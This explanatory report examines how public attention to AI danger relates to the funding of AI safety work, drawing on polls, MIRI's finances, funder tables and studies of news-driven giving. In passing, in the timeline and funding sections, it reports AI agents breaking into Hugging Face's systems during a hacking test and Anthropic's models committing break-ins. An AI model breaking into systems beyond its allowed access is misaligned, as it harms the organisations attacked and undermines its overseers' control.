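# Keeping donors and the public behind AI safety work when attention is low

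## What is a period of low attention, and is AI safety in one?

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Foundations, individual donors, governments and AI companies pay for the research. The laws that the field's advocates want depend on politicians, and indirectly on voters. Public interest in the dangers of AI has risen and fallen several times since 2022. Other causes that depend on donations and public support, from disease charities to environmental groups, have had to get through years when the public was focused on something else. Whether AI safety would keep its support through such years depends first on what "attention" means, because the word covers several things that surveys measure separately.

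A period of low attention is a time when salience, or how much an issue is on people's minds, is low or well below a recent peak. Concern is the worry people report when a survey names the issue. Support is action or approval, such as donating, voting, signing a petition or backing a policy. Concern and support may fall along with salience, but they don't have to, and American polls from 2026 show that the three can differ widely.

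### What Americans name, and what worries them when asked

The best-known measure of salience in the United States is a question from the polling company Gallup, which asks people what the most important problem facing the country is today. Interviewers offer no list of answers, and Gallup sorts the replies into categories. Most worries about AI would fall under "advancement of computers/technology". That category stood at 1% in December 2025 and in April, August and September 2026, and at less than half a percent in every other month from November 2025 to September 2026. The figures for March to September come from Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, those for January and February from its July results (Gallup, 2026), and those for November and December from a May release (Gallup, 2026).

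Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults in July, so an asterisk means fewer than six people and 1% means roughly a dozen. The margin of sampling error is four points, so the rise from July to August is far too small to show an effect from that summer's AI incidents. The category is also an imprecise measure of concern about AI, because it includes every worry about technology, while someone afraid of losing a job to AI might well be counted under unemployment. But the unemployment category was itself only 1% in September, so it could not have included many such people.

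The question's record on other subjects suggests that it could pick up a surge of interest in AI. The share of people naming war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February 2026 to 8% in April, fell to 3% by July and was back at 7% in September. The share naming immigration doubled from 10% to 20% between January and February and was down to 8% in May. People could also name more than one problem, and the September answers add up to 133%, so they did not have to leave out AI to name something else.

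Polls that name AI, by contrast, find widespread concern. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. In that poll, 57% called AI bad for society, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and a third saw a high risk of human extinction. Democrats worry more than Republicans on nearly every such question. For example, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks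 of AI very serious in a poll of 18 to 21 September.

Support is also high, at least in the weak sense of approving a policy. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), published just before the midterm elections of 3 November, describes a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems that outdo people at nearly everything. But approving a policy in a poll takes almost no effort and shows much less commitment than donating or changing a vote.

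The gap between salience and concern appears for most public problems. The table below compares answers to Gallup's open question with ratings from Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time*, in which respondents rate problems from a list. Both columns come from April 2026. The categories do not match exactly (Gallup counts all mentions of immigration, while Pew asks about illegal immigration), but the differences between the columns are too large for that to matter much.

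| Problem | Gallup: named unprompted as most important | Pew Research Center: "a very big problem" when named |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 11% | 66% |
| Immigration | 11% | 38% |
| Healthcare | 3% | 73% |
| Federal budget deficit | 2% | 64% |
| Violent crime | 2% | 47% |
| Climate and environment | 1% | 39% |
| Drug addiction | under 0.5% | 55% |
| Gun violence | under 0.5% | 49% |

The order of the problems also changes. More people rate drug addiction a very big problem than rate illegal immigration one, yet almost nobody brings up drug addiction. AI has no row because Pew's list of 13 problems does not include it, but its other readings are similar to those for climate change, which also has 1% in Gallup's table and is backed by large, long-lived organisations.

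Part of the explanation is probably that most people aren't intensely worried about AI. In the ABC poll, a majority said AI was bad for society, but only 17% said it was extremely bad. Respondents split almost evenly on its effect on their own lives, with 50% saying AI was good for them and 49% bad. People with such mixed views will often call AI a problem when a survey names it but seldom bring it up themselves.

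The midterm elections did little to change this. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that the economy was, by a wide margin, the topic voters most wanted candidates to talk about. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' leading priorities in late October. In the Voter Poll, a survey of 79,000 Americans, 39% named the economy as the most pressing issue, 32% the state of democracy, 14% immigration, 8% healthcare, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime, according to Portfolio's *Egyértelmű, miért bukott ekkorát Trump* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. These figures add up to 100%, so either AI was not on the list of answers or hardly anyone chose it. In November, two weeks after the vote, about 20% of Gallup's respondents named inflation or the cost of living, up from 13% in September, according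 to UA.News' *Задоволеність ситуацією у США впала до 18%*, a Ukrainian summary of the poll.

One AI issue did reach the campaign. Opposition to data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, seemed to unite voters who agreed on little else, according to Desjardins and Anderson's PBS report *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities of those who voted opposed having one built in their own community. This shows some public attention to AI, but it is attention to local construction, and voting against a data center does not imply support for research on controlling advanced AI. Voters who did care about that research had no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

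### Why attention fades

Anthony Downs, an American economist, described the usual course of public interest in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay on the environmental movement, and called it the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

1. The problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. A dramatic event brings sudden alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem if it tries.
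3. People learn what a solution would cost, in money and in arrangements from which many of them benefit.
4. Interest drains away. Some people lose heart, some find the subject too frightening to think about, others get bored, and by now a newer problem is usually in its second stage.
5. The problem lingers, mostly unsolved, with little attention and occasional revivals. The agencies and programmes that the second stage produced often survive.

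AI danger fits the first three stages fairly well, but the later ones less so. A small group of researchers worried about it for years before 2022, then a product launch brought it to the public's attention, and by 2025 governments were weighing safety rules against growth and competition with China. Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a problem hurts a minority, when its causes benefit many people or a powerful few, and when it can't hold the public's interest for long. AI clearly meets the second condition, but it hasn't met the third so far, because each new generation of systems brings fresh events to report. The cycle also has no timetable, so any rise and fall in attention can be made to fit it afterwards. This makes it useful for describing changes in attention but not for predicting them.

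A rival explanation is the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which the psychologist Elke Weber and others applied to climate change. It holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new fear pushes out an old one. If so, interest in AI danger would fall when a war or a recession arrives and should come back when that is over. If Downs is right, interest would fade even without a competing crisis, because people tire of the issue or balk at the cost.

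COVID-19 offered a test because it gave people a large new fear without changing the climate problem. Sisco and colleagues, in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (2023), used surveys and social-media posts to study how the pandemic affected attention to climate change and worry about it. Attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID rose. Worry about climate change did not fall in the same way, and people who worried more about COVID tended to worry more about climate change too. The researchers concluded that attention is the scarce resource. In this report's terms, a crisis elsewhere lowers salience but can leave concern intact.

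Pew's series complicates this a little. The share of Americans calling climate change a very big problem fell from 48% in September 2019 to 40% in June 2020. Over the same period, the share fell from 43% to 28% for illegal immigration, from 66% to 57% for the affordability of healthcare, and from 53% to 47% for the budget deficit. The pandemic seems to have crowded out concern itself, though people may have meant only that each problem was smaller than the pandemic. But later figures don't fit a strictly fixed pool of worry. Between February 2025 and April 2026, concern rose for ten of Pew's 13 problems and fell for only two. Polls from autumn 2026 don't fit it either. YouGov's September poll showed concern about AI rising quickly, and two weeks later YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported that inflation had reached its highest level yet as the most important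 issue. On balance, the evidence favours a limit on attention over a limit on worry, though a severe enough shock may reduce both.

### Highs and lows since 2022

No single data series tracks attention to AI danger over the whole period, so the dates below are based on events and how politicians and the press reacted to them.

- *November 2022 to mid-2023, high.* OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 30 May 2023 hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
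- *February 2025, low.* Governments met in Paris for the third summit in a series that had begun in Britain as the AI Safety Summit. The hosts had renamed it the AI Action Summit, the American vice-president JD Vance told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration.
- *August 2025, low.* OpenAI released GPT-5 after long anticipation. Many users were disappointed, and a number of commentators took the model as a sign that progress was slowing.
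- *July to autumn 2026, high.* OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. Heads of AI companies then called for a slower pace, and President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax.

By this measure, AI safety was in a period of low attention for much of 2025 but not in late 2026. Yet Gallup's technology figure never rose above 1% from November 2025 to September 2026, a span that includes part of the latest high. Attention rose and fell among journalists, officials and people who already followed the subject, and these are the people who open or close a policy window, the short time in which a law can pass. The subject had little salience among the general public to begin with. Public concern held through the quiet period. In Pew's surveys, 52% of Americans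 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in August 2023, and 50% were in June 2025, four months after the Paris summit.

### A threat that seems smaller and one that is smaller

Falling attention is sometimes a correct response to good news. According to Pew, half of Americans called unemployment a very big problem in June 2020, but 23% did in May 2022, after the unemployment rate had fallen from about 11% to under 4%. Concern about climate change also dropped in 2020, even though the climate was the same as it had been nine months earlier.

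The quiet of August 2025 resembles the climate case more than the unemployment one. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, found that GPT-5 managed longer tasks than any model it had tested before. The public could reasonably have worried less if GPT-5 had shown that AI progress was stalling, but it didn't. People were disappointed because they had expected more, and their disappointment was little evidence about the danger. A surge in attention calls for the same caution, because a frightening incident can make the threat seem larger overnight even when the systems involved have been in use for months.

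Sceptics will answer that the public overreacted in 2023 and that the calm which followed was a correction. Polls can't settle that, because they measure what people think of the threat rather than the threat itself. Capability tests, incident records and the results of safety research at least vary with the systems themselves. The question matters to anyone deciding whether to keep giving, because the money can do more good elsewhere if the danger has really shrunk. If people have only stopped talking about it, the work is as necessary as before and may have fewer backers.

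## Has money for AI safety followed public attention?

Money for AI safety has mostly not followed public attention. A small number of rich donors have paid for much of the field's work, and the most important of them became interested in AI danger years before the public did. Their giving has depended on their own views and wealth, and has sometimes moved opposite to public interest. Government money is the clearest exception, because large amounts arrived during the wave of attention in 2023. A few new private donors also came forward after the incidents of summer 2026.

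### The years without an audience

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was one of very few organisations working on how to keep a machine more intelligent than people from harming them. Hardly anyone outside a small circle of technology enthusiasts took the subject seriously, so the institute's financial accounts show how an AI safety group can survive with almost no public attention.

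The Singularity Institute had only about $32,000 at the end of 2004, according to *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of its tax filings. Its income began to grow in 2006, after Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 in donations. In 2007, Thiel and two other men together gave $323,000. A few large donors supplied most of the institute's money, though the reviewer had expected to find many small ones. Its savings would not have covered a year's spending, and in 2009 it had reported the theft of nearly $119,000.

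Thiel's offer became the pattern for later fundraising. In a matched fundraiser, a large donor promises to match what others give before a deadline, dollar for dollar, up to a limit. In the winter of 2010–11, MIRI announced that Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who ran a software startup, would match up to $125,000. Two winters later the limit was $115,000, according to MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012). The sums then grew quickly. A drive that ended in August 2013 raised $400,000, which MIRI (2013) called its largest fundraiser to date. The next winter, MIRI raised enough to receive all of a $250,000 match from Thiel.

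Three large donors still gave just over half of the money MIRI raised in the year to February 2014. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists $525,000 from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, $250,000 from Thiel and $100,000 from Tallinn.

The other source of income was the Singularity Summit, a conference the institute held every year from 2006 to 2012. The institute began charging for admission in 2008, and its staff told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that the event made a small profit. Programmes, mainly the Summit, supplied 30% of the institute's income in 2011. The institute then sold the conference to Singularity University, an education company, and programme income fell to almost nothing in 2013.

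The yearly figures below come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page of data from the institute's tax filings. Contributions exceed total income in 2014 and 2021 because the institute lost money on assets it sold.

| Year | Contributions ($m) | Total income ($m) | Spending ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 2011 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 2012 | 1.01 | 1.63 | 1.31 |
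| 2013 | 1.33 | 1.72 | 0.70 |
| 2014 | 1.24 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| 2015 | 1.58 | 1.66 | 1.65 |
| 2016 | 2.28 | 2.36 | 1.76 |
| 2017 | 5.85 | 5.94 | 2.12 |
| 2018 | 5.52 | 5.71 | 3.66 |
| 2019 | 4.55 | 4.76 | 6.05 |
| 2020 | 7.63 | 7.84 | 7.72 |
| 2021 | 25.77 | 25.56 | 6.81 |
| 2022 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 5.33 |
| 2023 | 1.20 | 1.86 | 6.88 |
| 2024 | 0.60 | 1.53 | 6.51 |

### Publicity in 2014, money in 2015

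Public interest in AI safety rose sharply in 2014. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines that outthink people, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk gave similar warnings to the press. In MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), its director wrote that public outreach about the institute's concerns had "massively increased", mostly thanks to other people. Yet contributions to MIRI fell from $1.33 million to $1.24 million.

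That comparison makes 2014 look worse than it was. McCaleb's first gift had inflated the 2013 total, and MIRI estimated that donations grew slightly excluding his gifts in both years. MIRI had also decided to focus on recruiting researchers instead of raising money. Even so, slight growth was a disappointing result for a year in which it received publicity it could never have afforded to buy.

A survey of MIRI's donors suggests why. The institute asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it. Of the 35 or so who answered, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on the blogs Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong, and four named his Harry Potter fan fiction. MIRI found it very hard to win donors who had not already spent time with these ideas, and it preferred to introduce newcomers to those communities before asking them for money. Millions of people could learn from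 a newspaper interview with Hawking that AI might be dangerous, but few would have gone on to read MIRI's mathematical papers and decide they were worth funding.

Donations rose the following year. Contributions to MIRI grew by 28% in 2015, and *2015 MIRI summer fundraiser* (Soares, 2015) reported a record $631,957 from 263 donors. That January, Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research to the Future of Life Institute, a new charity. His gift was about six times what MIRI received in all of 2015. Publicity may therefore bring in money after a delay, but Musk was responsible for a good part of the publicity as well as most of the new money, having recommended Bostrom's book to his followers the previous summer. The book persuaded him, and he could have given the same sum without any press coverage.

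### Large donors arrive, and one disappears

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna greatly increased funding for AI safety. They give mainly on the advice of Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Forbes India traces their early interest in AI to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of helping others. About a decade ago they gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, and in 2017 they put $30 million into OpenAI, then a small non-profit. They also became MIRI's main backers. Open Philanthropy described a grant to MIRI as part of its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, one of its areas of work on global catastrophes. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years from 2020.

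Apart from the excitement of 2014 and 2015, the public paid little attention to AI danger in these years, but spending on AI safety clearly rose a lot. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on it in 2019. The estimates use different methods, so they don't show the exact rate of growth.

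Some of that early money proved useful much later. Coefficient helped start Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and still funds it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood was one of two main outside organisations that OpenAI called in, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

MIRI's income fell from its highest level to its lowest as public attention rose. It received $25.8 million in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, largely because of cryptocurrency gifts from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and others. In 2023, when the media widely covered Yudkowsky's call for a halt to advanced AI, it received $1.2 million, less than it had received ten years earlier. In 2024 it received under $600,000, the lowest figure in the table. MIRI had ended 2021 with $29.6 million, enough for more than four years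 at that year's rate of spending, so it had little reason to ask for money, and the fall doesn't show that donors refused to give. Still, very few of the many people who heard its message in 2023 donated without being asked.

The field's largest loss of funding was also unrelated to the public's view of AI. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and several colleagues started the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. They planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, with AI safety among the main causes. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks later, so the field lost one of its two biggest funders just as the public began to notice its work.

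The shortage continued at the height of public interest. In August 2023, only three months after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction, the Long-Term Future Fund announced that it was unusually short of money. The fund used donations to make small grants to individuals and new projects. Applicants who might have gone to FTX a year earlier now had fewer funders to apply to. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, offered to add two dollars for every dollar the public gave, up to a limit, so it was again covering much of the gap.

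The fund's later decline coincided with falling attention, but lack of money was not its main problem by the time it closed. It gave away about $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in the quiet year of 2025, and it closed in August 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from a platform that funds projects in the field. It still had about $3.7 million when it closed, about three times what it had given in 2025. Its managers put the closure down partly to friction within their parent organisation over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics.

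Government funding, unlike philanthropy, seems to have followed public attention closely. It overtook philanthropy in about 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes or research programmes. Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, amid intense press coverage, and turned the taskforce into a permanent institute at the safety summit that November. Politicians answer to voters and newspapers, so it makes sense that they acted when the subject was in the news.

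AI companies also responded in October 2023, when their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, set up a safety fund of more than $10 million. By November 2026, the fund had named no new grantees that year and appeared to be winding down, so money that arrives when public attention is high may last for only one round of grants.

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy lobbied the United States Congress for strict safety laws, including a licensing system under which independent auditors would check the most powerful AI models. In about two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. It closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money.

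One of its former staff published an explanation that year and put much of the blame on funders' preference for research. By this account, AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, and less than 3% of AI safety money went to direct advocacy. Large funders employed about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, which might lead them to favour familiar work and people. Grant applicants also do better when a funder can see their results quickly. A research group can point to its papers, while a lobbying group may spend years building relationships before any bill passes.

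Funders had reasons to be cautious. A clumsy campaign can make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that is hard to repeal, whereas a failed research project usually wastes only money. Some funders also feared that a weak group would use up the limited time congressional staff have for the subject. People who knew about the funding decisions said the Center's failings mattered most. It had hired too fast and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and disagreement about its direction contributed to two founding members leaving. The former staff member later accepted that these mistakes had mattered more than they first seemed to.

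American tax law made fundraising harder, because donors can't deduct gifts to non-profits that exist mainly to lobby, and many foundations can't give to them at all. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money, did support the Center more than once, so not all funders were opposed to this kind of work.

The 3% figure is weaker evidence of bias than it looks because it comes from published grants, and funders may well keep political grants private. The former staff member gave a range of 1% to 15%. A funder with strict standards for advocacy would also be most likely to reject a group with visible management problems, so both explanations could be true. The Center ran out of money when attention was low, but neither side gave low attention as the reason. It had started in 2023, when interest was high, and never gained enough ordinary donors to keep it going after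 a few large funders turned it down.

### Who pays in 2025 and 2026

The table gives each funder's total from the November 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin. The totals are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The bulletin has no 2025 figure for Astralis or GTR.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who is behind it |
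|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn (all catastrophic risks) | mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | adviser to large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Swiss non-profit |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | over a dozen donors in several countries |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
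| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | training charity that Coefficient Giving supports |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | Jan Beckers, a German investor |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | donors on a public platform |
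| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | successor to the Long-Term Future Fund |

Some funders' figures involve more guesswork than others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its grants, but the figure for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is mostly a lump estimate. *Announcing Trace*, which introduced a larger database from Manifund, defends such estimates by arguing that a guess is more helpful than nothing. That is reasonable for someone looking for a grant, but the estimates are too rough for small differences between funders or years to mean much.

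Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the roughly $566 million in the 2025 column, or 72%. About $85 million of the $409 million came from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and leaving that out lowers the share to 67%. Including Astralis would lower it a little further. The column also leaves out governments and the safety teams inside AI companies, so the 72% applies only to the philanthropic funders listed. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, or the fortune of the couple who fund it fell, the effect on funding would be larger than anything the other listed funders could do in response.

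Coefficient Giving's share appears to fall to 54% of the column's total of about $1.85 billion in 2026, but neither figure covers AI alone, because Coefficient describes its $1 billion as grants from both its AI and its biosecurity funds. Other rows also include money from Moskovitz. He is funding $29 million of the grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and he was due to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which panels of evaluators recommend grants.

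The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the most useful yearly funding series because it covers a high, a low and another high in public attention. The fund distributed $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. Almost all of the increase in 2026 came from Moskovitz, who joined that year. Tallinn contributed $34 million to the main round, about as much as the fund had distributed in 2023, when attention was high, and in 2025, when it was low.

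Other funders gave more in 2025, when public attention was low. Longview more than doubled its giving from 2024. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported that its giving across all causes rose by over 50% in 2025, and that it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. The expansion of 2026 also began before that summer's incidents. In March, Coefficient's chief executive described preparations to give on a larger scale, and applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round closed in April. These donors were probably responding to the progress of AI systems, which continued through 2025 regardless of press coverage, and many of them had also grown richer from the technology industry.

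### Have new donors come forward?

The bulletin's compiler noted in the July 2026 edition that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors, and that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

The November figures mostly support this. Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all date from 2019 or earlier, and they account for nearly three-quarters of the total expected for 2026. Several of the newer funders pass on money from the same donors. The OpenAI Foundation is new, but it is hard to describe it as newly persuaded to care about AI safety, because its wealth is a stake in OpenAI and one of the company's co-founders runs its work on AI risks. The $250 million is also an estimate, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it described in June.

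More signs of new money appeared by the autumn. On 14 September Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years. The next day Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, announced a $5 million fund for safety research. In October the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power that it valued at $250 million, over five years, to research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. All three announcements came within a month, soon after a summer of alarming incidents, as one would expect if attention brings in money. Astralis may also have brought in new people, though it's unclear how many of its donors were already giving to AI safety elsewhere.

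These sums are still small compared with what the older funders give, and announcements don't always turn into grants. The Navigation Fund, McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money doesn't seem to have materialised, and the pledge is no longer on its website.

The remark may also have come too early to judge the effect of the public attention in 2023. Beckers co-founded his charity that year and made some grants, but he didn't make his large commitment until 2026. Rich people often take time to choose a cause, hire advisers and sell shares, so a surge of attention could lead to large gifts long after it has passed. If a three-year delay is usual, some of the money arriving in 2026 results from the attention in 2023, and the effects of the summer's incidents won't be clear for several years.

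New donors also need someone to find projects for them. In a September 2026 post, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving named staff time as the main limit on its growth. Its AI team went further in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, claiming that a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year and that the money would usually go unspent without that person. The team was recruiting, so it had a reason to make the job sound important. But if the claim is roughly right, new donors will depend on the same few advisers as existing donors, and adding donors would spread funding decisions less than it seems.

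## Do donations follow the news, and do other causes lose by it?

Donations from the general public follow the news, at least after natural disasters, and so does some government aid. Other causes seem to lose little money overall, though they may receive less for a few weeks after a big appeal. Almost all of this evidence comes from storms, earthquakes and other disasters that had already killed people. It also concerns ordinary donors and officials, not the handful of very rich people who pay for most AI safety work.

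### Separating the coverage from the disaster

Americans gave about $1.92 billion to victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, but only $150 million after an earthquake in Pakistan the following year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Drives Disaster Donations* (2008). News coverage may explain the gap, but so may other differences between the disasters. The tsunami killed about 230,000 people, hit beaches that many American tourists knew, and came five days before the deadline for that year's tax-deductible gifts. Worse disasters also attract more reporters and more money, so coverage and donations would rise together even if coverage had no effect on giving.

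To isolate the effect of news coverage, researchers look for something that changes the amount of coverage but is unrelated to how much help the victims need. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) uses competing news. In May 1999, for example, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day as a school shooting near Atlanta. The American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no relief from the US government. A similar storm struck about a year earlier, when there was less competing news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released relief money.

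Eisensee and Strömberg looked for the same pattern in 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. About a fifth received American relief, and about a tenth appeared on the networks' evening news. They measured competing news by whether the Olympic Games took place just after the disaster and by how many minutes the evening news spent on its top three items over the next 40 days. Neither measure was significantly related to the number of people a disaster killed or affected.

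Disasters were less likely to receive coverage or relief when there was more competing news. When the top three news items ran 2.4 minutes longer, the chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by 3. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 points and the chance of relief by about 6. To have the same chance of relief, a disaster at the busiest time for news had to kill about six times as many people as one at the quietest time.

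Dividing the fall in relief by the fall in coverage gives the effect of coverage. For borderline disasters, which make the news only when little else is happening, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of 25 points, and using the Olympics alone gives 110 points, which is more than a probability can change. The average effect across all disasters is probably no more than 16 points, because the worst disasters get relief with or without coverage and many small ones get none either way.

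A sensational trial or a war might also distract officials directly, regardless of what the networks broadcast. To test this, the researchers dropped the busiest third of each year and got a similar but much less precise estimate.

For a cause that is out of the news, this means officials are less likely to act in borderline cases. A minor AI incident might get no official response because it happened during a war, while a very serious one would get a response anyway. The comparison is limited because declaring a disaster is a much easier decision than passing a safety law. For most of the period, a declaration let the ambassador spend up to $25,000 at first, with more possible later. Related news can also help. Disasters were about 7% more likely to get coverage if the networks had reported one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days.

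Brown and Minty (2006), in *Media Coverage and Charitable Giving After the 2004 Tsunami*, collected daily figures for private online donations to eight American relief agencies over the 100 days after the tsunami. An extra minute of tsunami coverage on the evening news raised that day's donations by 13.2% of the daily average, and an extra 700-word newspaper story raised them by 18.2%. Brown and Minty then used news from the Iraq war to isolate the effect of television coverage, much as Eisensee and Strömberg had used the Olympics, and estimated it at between 13.2% and 13.9%.

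The war is a less convincing choice than the Olympics, because bad news from Iraq could have changed how willing people were to give as well as what they saw on television. The gains were also uneven. Television coverage had no detectable effect on gifts to two of the agencies, and a third seems to have lost gifts as coverage increased, though the evidence for that loss is weak. An organization therefore won't necessarily receive more money when its cause is in the news.

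The passage of time and a tax deadline also affected giving. Gifts declined as the weeks passed, even after Brown and Minty allowed for the fall in coverage. On 31 January 2005, the last day to make a tsunami gift that could be claimed against the previous year's taxes, gifts rose by about 220% of the daily average. About 17 extra minutes of evening news would have produced the same rise. Some of those donors would probably have given on another day, but a deadline can bring in donations even when news coverage doesn't.

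The type of harm affects how much coverage it gets. By Eisensee and Strömberg's estimate, a food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 people for every one killed by a volcano to have the same chance of appearing on the news. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar bias in 135 million articles published since 2016 by news sources in 123 countries. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received much more foreign coverage than floods, droughts and extreme heat. The type of story may matter too. After the 2008 cyclone in Myanmar, stories about events went with higher donations on the same day, while human-interest stories had no visible effect, according to Brown and Wong, in *Does the Type of News Coverage Influence Donations to Disaster Relief?*

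Much of the danger from AI grows gradually as systems become more capable, more like a drought than an earthquake. But reporters can cover a break-in by an AI agent in a day. If AI safety follows the same pattern, public donations will depend more on such incidents than on test results, even when the test results are better evidence of the danger.

### Lift and shift

Even if news coverage brings in money for one cause, that money might otherwise have gone to another. Lift is new giving that an appeal creates, while shift is giving that it moves from another charity or date.

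Suppose a donor normally gives £60 to a cancer charity every December and nothing to anyone else. In October, she gives £40 to a flood appeal. The table shows three ways the rest of her year might go.

| What the donor does | Flood appeal, October | Cancer charity, October | Cancer charity, December | Year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal | £0 | £0 | £60 | £60 |
| Gives extra money | £40 | £0 | £60 | £100 |
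| Takes the money from the cancer charity | £40 | £0 | £20 | £60 |
| Gives extra and pays the cancer charity early | £40 | £60 | £0 | £100 |

Her £40 is lift in the second row and shift in the third. In the last row, the appeal lifts her giving by £40 and brings her cancer gift forward by two months. The flood would seem to have helped the cancer charity in October and hurt it in December, but the charity receives the same £60 over the year. To tell these cases apart, a study needs records of gifts to many charities over many months.

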